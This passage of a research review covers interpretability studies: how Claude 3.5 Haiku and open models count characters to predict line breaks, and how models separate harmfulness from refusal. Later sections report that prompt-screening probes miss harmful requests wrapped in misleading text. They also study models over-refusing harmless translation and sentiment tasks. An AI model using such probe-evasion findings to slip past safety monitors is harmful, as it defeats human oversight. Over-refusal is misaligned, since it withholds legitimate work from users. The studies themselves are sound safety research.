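If the model uses these regions, moving each English activation to the point in the Chinese region where the output changes most slowly should work better than moving every activation by the same amount. On 10,000 tokens of web text, the best fixed amount produced a Chinese token 74.8% of the time, and moving to the slowest point produced one 77.9% of the time. Choosing the best amount for each token by looking at the output gave 82.4%, so moving to the slowest point achieved about two-fifths of the possible improvement. On Wikipedia text it achieved only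 about a tenth, raising the rate from 68.1% to 69.1%, compared with 79.1% for the best amount per token.

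## How a language model decides to end a line of text

Emails, scanned books and source code often have lines of limited width. Language models learn to predict where these lines end, which requires working out whether the next word still fits. Counting characters gives the correct answer, so the decision boundary has a known meaning. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, makes this decision.

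The main example has lines of at most 50 characters. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Eight are left, but "aluminum." needs ten, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so the right prediction is a line break. In a matching prompt about element 50, the answer is "tin.", which needs five and fits.

Haiku receives tokens as integers that don't show how many characters they contain, and the prompt doesn't include the line width. The prompt's first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so that line is consistent with any width from 49 to 52. Haiku still gave the line break a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues also rewrapped ordinary prose to widths between 15 and 150, and by the third line Haiku gave high probability to line breaks in the right places.

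### Ten features for one quantity

The researchers started with an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt raise or lower one another's activation and, eventually, the score of the output token. The features came from a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that reconstructs activations at several layers from one shared dictionary.

In the graph for the aluminum prompt, features for the width of the previous line and features for the position in the current line feed into features for the distance from the limit. These distance features, together with features for the expected word, "aluminum", activate features that predict a line break.

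Two position features were active on the word "called". One seemed to respond to character counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other to roughly 45 to 65. To find more, the researchers averaged every feature's strength at each count, and ten features stood out. Each rises and falls smoothly over its own range of counts. The ranges overlap and are wider at higher counts. Two features are active at most counts, and their relative strengths narrow down the count. For example, if one feature peaked at 40 and the next at 50, strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 would indicate a count of about 42.

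This pattern suggested that the features were parts of a continuous structure. The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, which gave 150 points in activation space. Joining these points in order gives a twisting curve, which Gurnee and colleagues call a feature manifold. The count alone determines the position along the curve, but the curve bends through six dimensions, the principal components that account for 95% of the variance among the points. Activations rebuilt from the ten features alone follow nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

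### Why the count lies on a curve

A linear probe predicted the count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. This shows that one direction tracks the count, but not that the model stores the count along a straight line. For example, if the counts 1, 2, 3 and 4 lie at (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 2), (−1, 0, 3) and (0, −1, 4), a probe that reads the third coordinate has an R² of 1 even though the points lie on a spiral.

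If character counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters, which is enough to get many line breaks wrong. A more detailed probe, which chose among 150 possible counts, also had a typical error of five.

A curve makes the count and the width easy to compare. An attention head sets its weights using dot products between a vector from the current position, the query, and a vector from each earlier position, the key. If the count and the width were single numbers, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 42 would then score higher in a 100-character line (4,200) than in a 50-character line (2,100), even though the longer line is far from full. If they are points on a circle, the dot product is highest when they match. For example, if each number n sits at an angle of 2n degrees on a unit circle, a count of 42 is at 84° and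 a width of 50 is at 100°. Their dot product is cos 16° ≈ 0.96, and it reaches 1 only when the count equals the width.

The other advantage is resolution. On this circle, the counts 42 and 45 are 6° apart and have a similarity of 0.995, so a little noise would hide the difference. On a second circle, where the count c sits at 10c degrees, they are 30° apart and have a similarity of 0.87. Using both circles takes four dimensions, and more circles would allow finer distinctions.

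However, distant counts can look alike, because counts 36 apart coincide on the second circle. Averaged over both circles, the similarity is 0.93 for counts 3 apart, −0.10 for counts 18 apart and 0.65 for counts 36 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in Haiku, where similarity falls below zero and then rises again, and they call it ringing. They show that ringing appears whenever many points that should resemble only their neighbours must fit into a few dimensions. A curve built from circles like these explained at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku than the same number of principal components did.

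### How attention heads count characters

Five attention heads in the model's first layer do much of the counting. At the start of a line, each attends to the previous line break. After a number of tokens that differs between heads, it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens instead. The attention remaining on the line break therefore indicates how many tokens have passed.

The head converts the number of tokens since the line break into characters using an average token length of about four, then adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter. Suppose a head keeps its attention on the line break for four tokens and can then spread it over eight. Full attention on the line break corresponds to about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. No attention on it means at least twelve tokens have passed, or about 48 characters.

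The output of each of these heads lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. The five heads' combined output predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

### Comparing the count with the width

The model stores the width of a line at the line break that ends it, and this width has its own curve and features. In the residual stream, this curve is only weakly aligned with the curve for character count. Gurnee and colleagues compared the probe directions for each count with those for each width, and the highest cosine similarity they found was about 0.25.

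Some attention heads, called boundary heads, align the directions that represent counts with those that represent widths. After multiplication by a boundary head's query and key matrices, the highest similarity between the two sets is close to 1, and each count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself. In a randomly chosen head from the same layer, the two sets showed almost no relation.

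On the circle from the earlier example, a head could do this by rotating every count forward by 10°, or five characters. Its attention to the line break would then peak five characters before the line width, at a count of 45 for a width of 50 and 75 for a width of 80, so the same rotation works for every width. In the aluminum prompt, the count of 42 would move from 84° to 94°, close to the line width at 100°.

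One boundary head in Haiku gives similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain in the line, so its output alone leaves the number ambiguous. The model therefore uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. In the set that the researchers examined, one head's output varies most when 0–10 or 15–20 characters remain, another's when 10–20 remain, and the third's when 5–15 remain. Each output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum follows a curve in two dimensions, along which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced.

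### A flat boundary between breaking and continuing

The model still has to compare the characters remaining with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this comparison about 90% of the way through the model. They averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining, from 1 to 15, and separately for each length of the next token. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces and were only moderately curved.

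The simplest version of this arrangement is a plane, with the characters remaining, r, along the horizontal axis and the characters needed, n, along the vertical axis:

| Characters needed | 2 remaining | 5 remaining | 8 remaining | 10 remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | break | break | break | word |
| 8 | break | break | word | word |
| 5 | break | word | word | word |
| 2 | word | word | word | word |

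The straight diagonal boundary n − r − 0.5 = 0 separates the breaks from the words. The 0.5 allows a word that fits exactly to stay on the line. (The paper reverses the condition for a break, apparently by mistake.) "Aluminum." is at (8, 10) and scores 1.5, so the line should break. "Tin." is at (8, 5) and scores −3.5, so the line should continue.

If both quantities lay along the same direction and added up, "aluminum." would be at 8 + 10 = 18. A three-character word with 15 characters remaining would also be at 18, so no boundary could separate the two cases, even though the short word fits and "aluminum." doesn't.

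The directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular for a flat boundary to exist, but the angle between them affects how much noise the decision can tolerate. If both have length 1 and meet at an angle φ, a point's distance from the boundary is

|n − r − 0.5| × sin(φ/2)

For "aluminum." this is 1.06 at 90° and only 0.26 at 20°.

The researchers used the averages in three dimensions to find a separating plane, then tested it on individual activations from real text. The plane predicted whether the next token should be a line break with an AUC of 0.91. Some errors come from reducing the activation to three dimensions, and others from cases where Haiku predicts the wrong word. The AUC measures how well the plane's predictions match the text, not Haiku's predictions, so it doesn't show that Haiku uses this plane.

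The attribution graph gives separate evidence that the model combines the two quantities. The most influential feature for the aluminum prompt is active when the next word would overrun the line. Its two strongest inputs are a feature for "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching limit. Other features are active when the next word barely fits, and these make a line break less likely.

Whether Haiku ends a line seems to depend mainly on the length of its most likely next word. The researchers tested whether Haiku instead moves the probability of every word that is too long to the line break. They removed the line breaks from a prompt and compared the predictions at the same place, and the two distributions were too different to fit that explanation.

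### Changing the count inside the model

These measurements show that the count is present in a useful form. To test whether Haiku depends on it, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the count subspace at one early layer. Prediction error rose sharply where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. Ablating the two-dimensional subspace for the characters remaining had the same effect.

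They also replaced the count on the aluminum prompt with other values. If μ₄₂ is the average activation at a count of 42 and μ_c is the average at a count of c, the patched activation is

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

This intervention changes one known quantity and leaves everything else specific to the prompt in place, unlike the experiments that mixed activations from unrelated prompts. The researchers applied it at three early layers and to the last two words, so that the counts at "called" and "also" stayed consistent. Changing the activations only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether Haiku ended the line. Later in the model, replacing the number of characters remaining also changed the prediction.

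In files that record changes to computer code, some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" as they normally attend to line breaks. The string marks a place where a new count might sensibly begin. As a further test, the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length. The heads attended to it there too, and the insertion disrupted the prediction of a line break.

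The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. The few with a large effect were mostly code symbols such as "||" and "}}". Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to change the prediction more, but code symbols could also affect the prediction in other ways. This correlation is therefore weaker evidence than the result for "@@", which they chose because of how the heads behave elsewhere.

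### What the features contributed

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task using only probes and patching, and made little progress. They trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width, and didn't expect the width to be present only at line breaks. The attribution graph showed them which quantities to look for and where.

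Dozens of the features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the texts that activated them didn't reveal how they differed. Their roles became clear only when the researchers measured them on text with controlled line widths.

Features also made the explanation more complicated than necessary. If ten features represent the count and ten represent the width, describing how a boundary head compares them takes a hundred pairwise interactions, while describing it with the curves takes one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax. They could avoid it because they could calculate the count for every token. The same approach is much harder for a concept with no obvious scale.

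Crosscoders of different sizes learned count features with very similar ranges, so this division of the curve is more stable than many of the SAE features discussed earlier. There was still some splitting, with three features covering counts of about 20 to 45. One was active at all line widths, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

### The same task in open models

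Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the curve in models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents to 150 characters and checked how often each model's top prediction was a line break where one belonged. They also trained a linear probe for the count at every layer. The last column shows how much of the variance among the average activations three principal components capture:

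| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer for the probe | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (range for Gemma 3) | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for GPT-2) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The models that were good at the task had smooth curves like Haiku's, though usually in later layers. GPT-2's curve was less orderly. Size doesn't explain the differences, since even the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410M. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the training data matter more.

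A model whose count is easier for a probe to read doesn't necessarily predict line breaks better. The probe did slightly better on Pythia-160M than on Pythia-410M, although Pythia-410M predicted nearly twice as many line breaks correctly. Gemma 3 also predicted line breaks well, but the probe scored poorly on it.

In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2 models measured, the curve completed a turn about every 155 characters, so it made roughly one turn over lines of at most 150 characters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found the same turn length in Llama-3.1-8B and then tested longer lines. With lines extended to 300 characters, the share of variance that an ideal helix captured fell from 0.69 to 0.18, because the curve bent only once instead of making a second turn in the same three dimensions.

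Todd and colleagues also tested whether Llama uses the curve. Ablating the three main principal components at layer 5 raised the average error at a line width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while ablating random directions had no effect. They had also used three probes to define a helix. Ablating those directions had little effect at line widths within the range used to train the probes, so the model didn't depend on the directions the probes used to read the count.

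Next, the researchers trained small additions to the model's weights that pushed its activations toward an ideal helix, without using the correct line breaks as a training signal. The average error over all widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training on line breaks. Most of the improvement came from changes in directions outside the helix, since copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9. Training a single probe direction to match the count, without a helix, lowered the error to 7.9, so the curved shape added little.

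*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that the averages in Gemma 3 4B formed a clear spiral at layers 18 to 22 but little more than a line in layers 0 to 5, where the count subspace had a stronger causal effect. The layer where the curve looks clearest may therefore not be the one where it matters most.

They also examined features from a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. Seven of the eight cleanest count features at layer 20 closely matched single neurons. Across all layers, only 27 of 142 candidate features matched single neurons that closely, though the candidates were selected with a loose test.

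### Counting down in other tasks

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found similar heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger open model. They asked it to write sentences with a set number of words and a set final word. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another from the middle, and the third right at the end.

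The same heads take part when the model has to infer the target. The researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length, followed by a third, and checked where it predicted the third would end. They then patched activations from the ends of two shorter strings, of 10 to 24 characters, into prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

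The vectors for position and target length lie on matching curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku. In two of the three heads, they match best when the position equals the target length, while the third head pairs early positions with longer targets.

To look for other uses of these heads, the researchers built probes from the heads' average output near the end of a sentence and ran the probes on ordinary text. The probes were highly active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, file hashes and table cells. The researchers selected these examples by hand. They didn't ablate the heads on these texts, so whether the heads control where the texts end is untested.

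### Other ordered quantities

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) found more mixed results for five quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B: bracket nesting depth, code indentation, table row, table column and a number's order of magnitude. For bracket depth and table column, one principal component accounted for more than 90% of the variance among the averages. Orders of magnitude needed four or five components and showed no clear order along them, even though the best probes predicted them with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69. None of the SAE features examined rose or fell steadily with magnitude.

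The paper counts bracket depth as a success, but the evidence for a curve is weak. In Gemma-2-2B, the average directions for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, while the one for depth 0 is clearly different. As with massive activations, one distant point is enough to produce a dominant component, whether or not the other depths lie in order. The bracket probes were also at least 99% accurate on training examples but only 53% to 57% accurate on new ones.

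In Qwen3-4B, the first component's share for indentation and table rows jumps to nearly 100% in the middle layers. Bassi and Tomar interpret this as a collapse to a one-dimensional curve, but massive activations can produce the same jump. Replacing the main components made the probes much less accurate for every quantity, which shows that these components carry the information. Bassi and Tomar didn't test whether replacing them changed the models' output.

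Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* how well SAEs represent the curves and surfaces for concepts such as years, days of the week, colours and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs used many more features than the small group that could in principle cover the few dimensions of such a shape, and the features overlapped. The researchers call this dilution. Among the features for years, some tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Many different sets of overlapping features can cover the same shape, and the researchers suggest this is one reason SAEs learn different features from run to run.

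They also tried to put the pieces back together automatically. Their method ignores the features' strengths and records only whether each feature i is active (s_i = 1) or silent (s_i = −1). It then fits a probability to every combination:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

Here h_i accounts for how often feature i is active overall, and J_ij accounts for whether features i and j are active together more or less often than expected given the other features. Two features that cover different parts of the same curve may rarely be active together, so the method treats both strongly negative and strongly positive values of J_ij as links.

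In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, these links separated the three concepts well, but the similarity of the features' directions did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group the researchers hadn't looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Features that respond to several concepts still blur the groups. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround until there are dictionaries designed to learn whole shapes.

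## Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Whether a request is harmful is a matter of judgement, so researchers have to supply the labels, often by taking harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another. They then look for the boundary between the two in the model's activations before it starts to reply.

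### A direction for each layer and position

The usual method is the difference-of-means probe introduced earlier, with its direction scaled to length 1 and computed separately at each layer ℓ and token position t. If μ_harmful and μ_harmless are the average activations there for the two sets of requests, the direction is

v(ℓ, t) = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Suppose two harmful requests give activations of (5, 1) and (3, 1), and two harmless ones give (1, 4) and (1, 6). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 5). Their difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, −0.8). The averages score 1.6 and −3.4 along v, and the boundary is midway between them, at −0.9. A new request at (3, 2) scores 0.2 and counts as harmful, while one at (2, 3) scores −1.2 and counts as harmless.

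Measuring a 32-layer model at five positions gives 160 such directions. Researchers usually keep the one that best separates the two sets, or train a logistic regression probe at each layer and compare accuracies. Either way, the final test needs requests that were not used to make that choice.

Work published in 2024 tied refusal in chat models largely to a single direction in their activations. But if a model refuses every harmful request in the data and answers every harmless one, the labels "harmful" and "refused" apply to the same requests, so the calculation used to find the direction cannot show whether it represents harmfulness or refusal.

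### Requests where harm and refusal come apart

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined two kinds of mistake, harmless requests that the model refused and harmful ones that it answered. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which differ because chat models add formatting tokens after the request. They then checked whether the activations for each mistake were closer to those for harmful requests that the model had correctly refused or to those for harmless requests that it had correctly answered.

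At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, and harmless requests that the model refused tended to lie near the other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model refused, and those same requests lay near the refused harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues call the difference of means at the first position the harmfulness direction and the difference of means at the second the refusal direction. According to their slides, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

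A low cosine is weak evidence by itself, because almost any two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and a model might represent the same property differently at different positions. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed both directions from the same 600 prompts, changing only the position, and added a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the response. In Llama-3.1-8B, all four directions were closely aligned around layer 12. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions were still aligned with each other, as were the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular. So the change of position doesn't explain the separation, which also depends on the layer.

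Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations of a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so refusals can't show what the harmfulness direction represents. Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

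The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than produce words of refusal, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal. The second is harder to interpret, because if the refusal direction makes "No" more likely in any context, it could hide a change in the model's judgement. When Zhao and colleagues summarised the work on a web forum, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. They agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by prompting words associated with refusal.

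Two later experiments also found the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly perpendicular, but they differed in how clearly the models separated harmful requests from harmless ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) built its harmfulness direction from matched pairs of requests. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, that direction had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction, and the average scores of harmful and harmless requests were 5.01 standard deviations apart. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model, where the gap was never more than 0.95 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 5.01 corresponds to an AUC above 0.999, and a gap of 0.95 to an AUC of about 0.75.

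In the multilingual model, harmful and harmless requests were most clearly separated at layer 9. The change in activations that accompanied refusal grew from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, but activations generally grow with depth, so part of that increase may be unrelated to refusal. The cosine between this change and the harm direction did not exceed 0.10 at any layer, which is stronger evidence that the two differ.

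### Attention, MLPs and separability gain

If recognition and refusal are separate, different parts of the model may produce them. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared attention with MLPs in 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Each pair has a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruct model, trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

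They first trained probes for harm on the vector that each attention layer or MLP adds to the residual stream. In all 36 models, the average AUC was higher for attention, and the difference was largest in early layers. But an addition can contain information that the residual stream already has. To measure what is new, Weng and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream before and after each addition and defined the separability gain as the change in AUC:

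attention gain = AUC(after attention) − AUC(before attention)

MLP gain = AUC(after MLP) − AUC(after attention)

If the three AUCs in one layer are 0.80, 0.88 and 0.87, attention has a gain of 0.08 and the MLP a gain of −0.01. A probe on the MLP's output alone could still do very well.

Attention gains were positive and concentrated in early layers, while MLP gains were close to zero or slightly negative. The architecture explains part of this difference. In the instruct models, the researchers measured at the position just before the answer. That position normally holds the same formatting token in every prompt, so its vector starts out the same for harmful and harmless requests, and only attention can bring in information about the request. An MLP could still make that information easier to extract with a linear probe, but the MLP gains suggest that this happens little.

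For refusal, the researchers applied the model's final matrix directly to intermediate activations, which gives a logit z for every token, as if the model had to answer at once. They chose one set of tokens typical of refusals and another typical of compliance, and scored each activation h by

R(h) = log Σ_refusal exp(z) − log Σ_compliance exp(z)

The change in R across an attention layer or MLP is the amount of refusal that component writes. Subtracting the average change for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones measures how much more refusal the component writes for harmful requests. If an MLP raises R by an average of 3 on harmful requests and 0.5 on harmless ones, the difference is 2.5.

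This difference, summed over layers, was larger for MLPs than for attention in all 18 instruct models. It was also larger for each instruct model's MLPs than for its base model's, although probes for harm generally did no better after the extra training. The last quarter of the network contributed a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive writing in base models and 64% in instruct models.

That shift towards late layers is less certain than the increase in strength. The base and instruct models had received differently formatted prompts. When the researchers gave six pairs identical text and measured at the same token, MLP writing was stronger in all six instruct models, but late layers' share of it rose in only two. The score also favours late layers, because an early layer may contribute to a refusal in a form that the final matrix can't yet decode. Three alternative sets of tokens gave similar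 results in three models, but those scores all depend on the same matrix.

In six models that reason in text before answering, probes could detect harm throughout the reasoning, though less accurately in the middle. MLPs added little to the refusal signal during the reasoning and a lot just before the first word of the answer. The same jump occurred with reasoning switched off, so it is tied to the start of the answer.

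To test whether the two stages are connected, the researchers patched attention outputs from harmful requests into runs on matched harmless ones, at layers where probes detected harm well. In a further run, they also reset selected later MLPs to their original outputs. The table shows how many of 100 harmless requests each model refused, with reasoning off:

| Model | Normal run | Attention patched | Attention patched, MLPs reset |
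|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |

In three of the four models, information from attention caused refusals, mostly through later MLPs. In a separate test on those three models, resetting attention outputs at the same late layers removed at most 19% of the shift in R, compared with 27% to 83% for MLPs. Which MLPs were reset mattered less in some models. In Gemma, resetting the selected MLPs removed 82% of the shift, and resetting a random set of later MLPs removed 74%. The patch had no effect on refusals in the fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B. With reasoning switched on, it changed the number of refusals by at most two in the three models tested.

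### What a probe on the last token misses

Some safety systems use a probe to check a prompt before the model replies. These probes often read only the last token, which can attend to everything before it. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained such probes for three models on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. The probes detected about 95% of new harmful requests. When the same requests were embedded in longer, misleading text, detection fell to 72% in Llama-3.1-8B, 87% in Mistral-7B and 64% in OLMo3-7B.

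Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful requests, but the probes already flagged 23% to 36% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Making the probes larger didn't reliably improve detection. They first reduce each activation to 64 numbers, and increasing this to 1,024 raised detection to 78% in Llama but lowered it to 56% in OLMo3.

Doda then measured how much the 64 numbers preserve of the difference between the average harmless training request and the average missed request. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of that difference's squared length lay within the 64-dimensional space that the probe uses, compared with 9% to 13% for the difference between ordinary harmful and harmless requests. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have about 1.6% (64/4,096) of its squared length there. The surrounding text therefore moves the last activation mostly in directions outside that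 space.

In 279 missed prompts where Doda could locate the original request, the same probe gave a high score within the request, but the score had fallen by the last token. This doesn't prove much alone, because the probe also gave a high score somewhere in every harmless prompt, so a detector that used the highest score in each prompt would flag all the harmless ones too.

Doda got better results from the whole sequence of activations. After reducing each activation to 64 principal components, he fitted one hidden Markov model to harmful prompts and another to harmless ones. Such a model assigns a probability to a sequence by treating it as a series of moves between hidden states, here two. A prompt with T tokens gets the score

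s = (log p_harmful − log p_harmless) / T

where each p is the probability density that one of the two models assigns to the sequence. This method caught 90% to 94% of the prompts that the last-token probes had missed, and it flagged only 6% to 15% of the harmless ones. It may partly be detecting the unusual surrounding text. Testing that would require harmless requests embedded in the same text, which the main comparison doesn't include. Doda also lists tests that control for prompt length as future work.

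Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token group by whether the model will refuse, which suggests another reason to look at earlier tokens. Their detector uses activations from the end of the request, before that last token. On harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, it was 75% accurate with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

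Chua and colleagues found that activations during a harmful response indicated harm even when activations at the prompt had not. Detecting harm at that stage is easier than recognising a harmful request before the model responds, because the model is already processing the harmful text.

### Refusing harmless requests

Models also refuse requests they should answer, such as translating a sentence that mentions violence. This is called over-refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared it with justified refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. Across five tasks, including translation, sentiment analysis and rephrasing, they collected 48 over-refusals, 75 justified refusals and 157 harmless requests that the model answered. All the over-refusals came from translation and sentiment analysis.

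They trained three logistic regression probes at each layer and tested them on held-out examples:

| What the probe distinguishes | Result by layer |
|---|---|
| The five tasks | 80% accurate at the first layer, 99% by layer 6 |
| Over-refusals and answered harmless requests | Improves gradually, best in the middle layers |
| Over-refusals and justified refusals | Almost perfect from the first layer |

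Maskey and colleagues warn that the last result, which looks like the clearest, may reflect the wording of the prompts. The harmful instructions use different words from the harmless tasks, and the texts come from different datasets. A probe could separate them at the first layer by vocabulary alone, before the model has computed whether a request is harmful. The second comparison is more informative because both groups are harmless tasks, although some of their texts also come from different datasets.

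In the middle layers, activations grouped mainly by task. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and around 0 for overlapping ones. The score reached 0.45 for grouping by task at layer 12, but only 0.17 for grouping requests within a task by whether the model refused or answered them. The activations for a harmless translation request that the model refuses are therefore much like those for any other translation request, with a small shift. The average direction of that shift had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for justified refusal at layer 17, so the two are only partly aligned.

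Maskey and colleagues also counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance in each group. They found that over-refusals consistently needed more components than justified refusals, and they take this as evidence that over-refusal occupies a subspace of several dimensions. For justified refusals, a single direction captured 79.7% of the set of directions computed separately for each task. However, the component count reflects everything that varies among the prompts, including topic and language, and not just the dimensions that cause refusal. Because there were 48 examples from two tasks, the count also depends heavily on which prompts happened to be refused.

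The two accounts of over-refusal described earlier differ slightly. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the request, the activations for refused harmless requests are closer to those for other harmless requests than to those for harmful ones, which suggests that the mistake happens after recognition. Weng and colleagues found that these requests scored higher for harm than similar ones that the model answered, though lower than harmful ones. Both findings can be true if a moderate harm signal is enough to trigger refusal.

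### What a clean boundary proves

Many probes for harm may be detecting wording instead. Activations have so many dimensions that a probe can separate the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones without detecting harm. Testing the probe on held-out prompts from the same two collections doesn't settle the question, because those prompts differ in vocabulary and sentence form in the same ways.

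Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how much this matters. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts, but simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Finally, they had the harmless versions rephrased. This table shows how often the probes were right on requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions:

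| Model | Original harmful requests | Harmless, same form | Harmless, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes labelled about three-quarters of the harmless requests as harmful when the requests kept the original form. The probes also did badly on new collections of harmful requests. The accuracy of one trained for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.4% to 0.4%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the probe consistently labelled the new requests as harmless, perhaps because they were worded as instructions, like its harmless training examples.

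These results show that the boundaries were in the wrong place, but they don't show that the activations lack information about harm. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on where the boundary lies, and they mainly used last-layer activations at the last token. AUC on matched requests is a better test of whether the information is there. The informal report *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* (Maruyama, Pace and colleagues, 2026) gives this AUC for 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from random weights to the finished chat model.

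On ordinary held-out data, the difference of means had an AUC of about 0.9 even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. Rewording the test prompts lowered the AUC to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but it stayed close to 1 for privacy violations and violence. On Wang and colleagues' harmful requests and their harmless versions with the same form, AUC was near chance for the untrained model and generally rose with training. The trained model therefore contains information about harm beyond the wording, but results on ordinary held-out data greatly exaggerate how much of the boundary depends on that information.

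Any of these probes could be checked against an untrained model with little extra compute. Weng and colleagues shuffled the labels in their reasoning experiment, but this can't replace the comparison because shuffling removes the labels' link with wording as well as their link with harm. Their matched pairs address the wording problem more directly. A stricter test would set both the direction and the threshold on matched pairs from one source, then report errors on matched pairs from another.

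Interventions are needed to show that the model uses the direction. Maruyama and colleagues added directions from six checkpoints to the finished Olmo model. Directions from the earliest checkpoints either produced incoherent text or failed to control refusal reliably, despite their high AUC. Those from about 100,000 training steps onward raised the refusal rate, in some cases from 31% to nearly 100%. The early directions might have failed only because later training reorganised activation space. A higher refusal rate shows that a direction influences behaviour, but not that it represents harm, because the refusal direction also produces refusals. Zhao and colleagues' question about the cake is a more specific test, and it could be repeated with directions computed from matched requests.

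## Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

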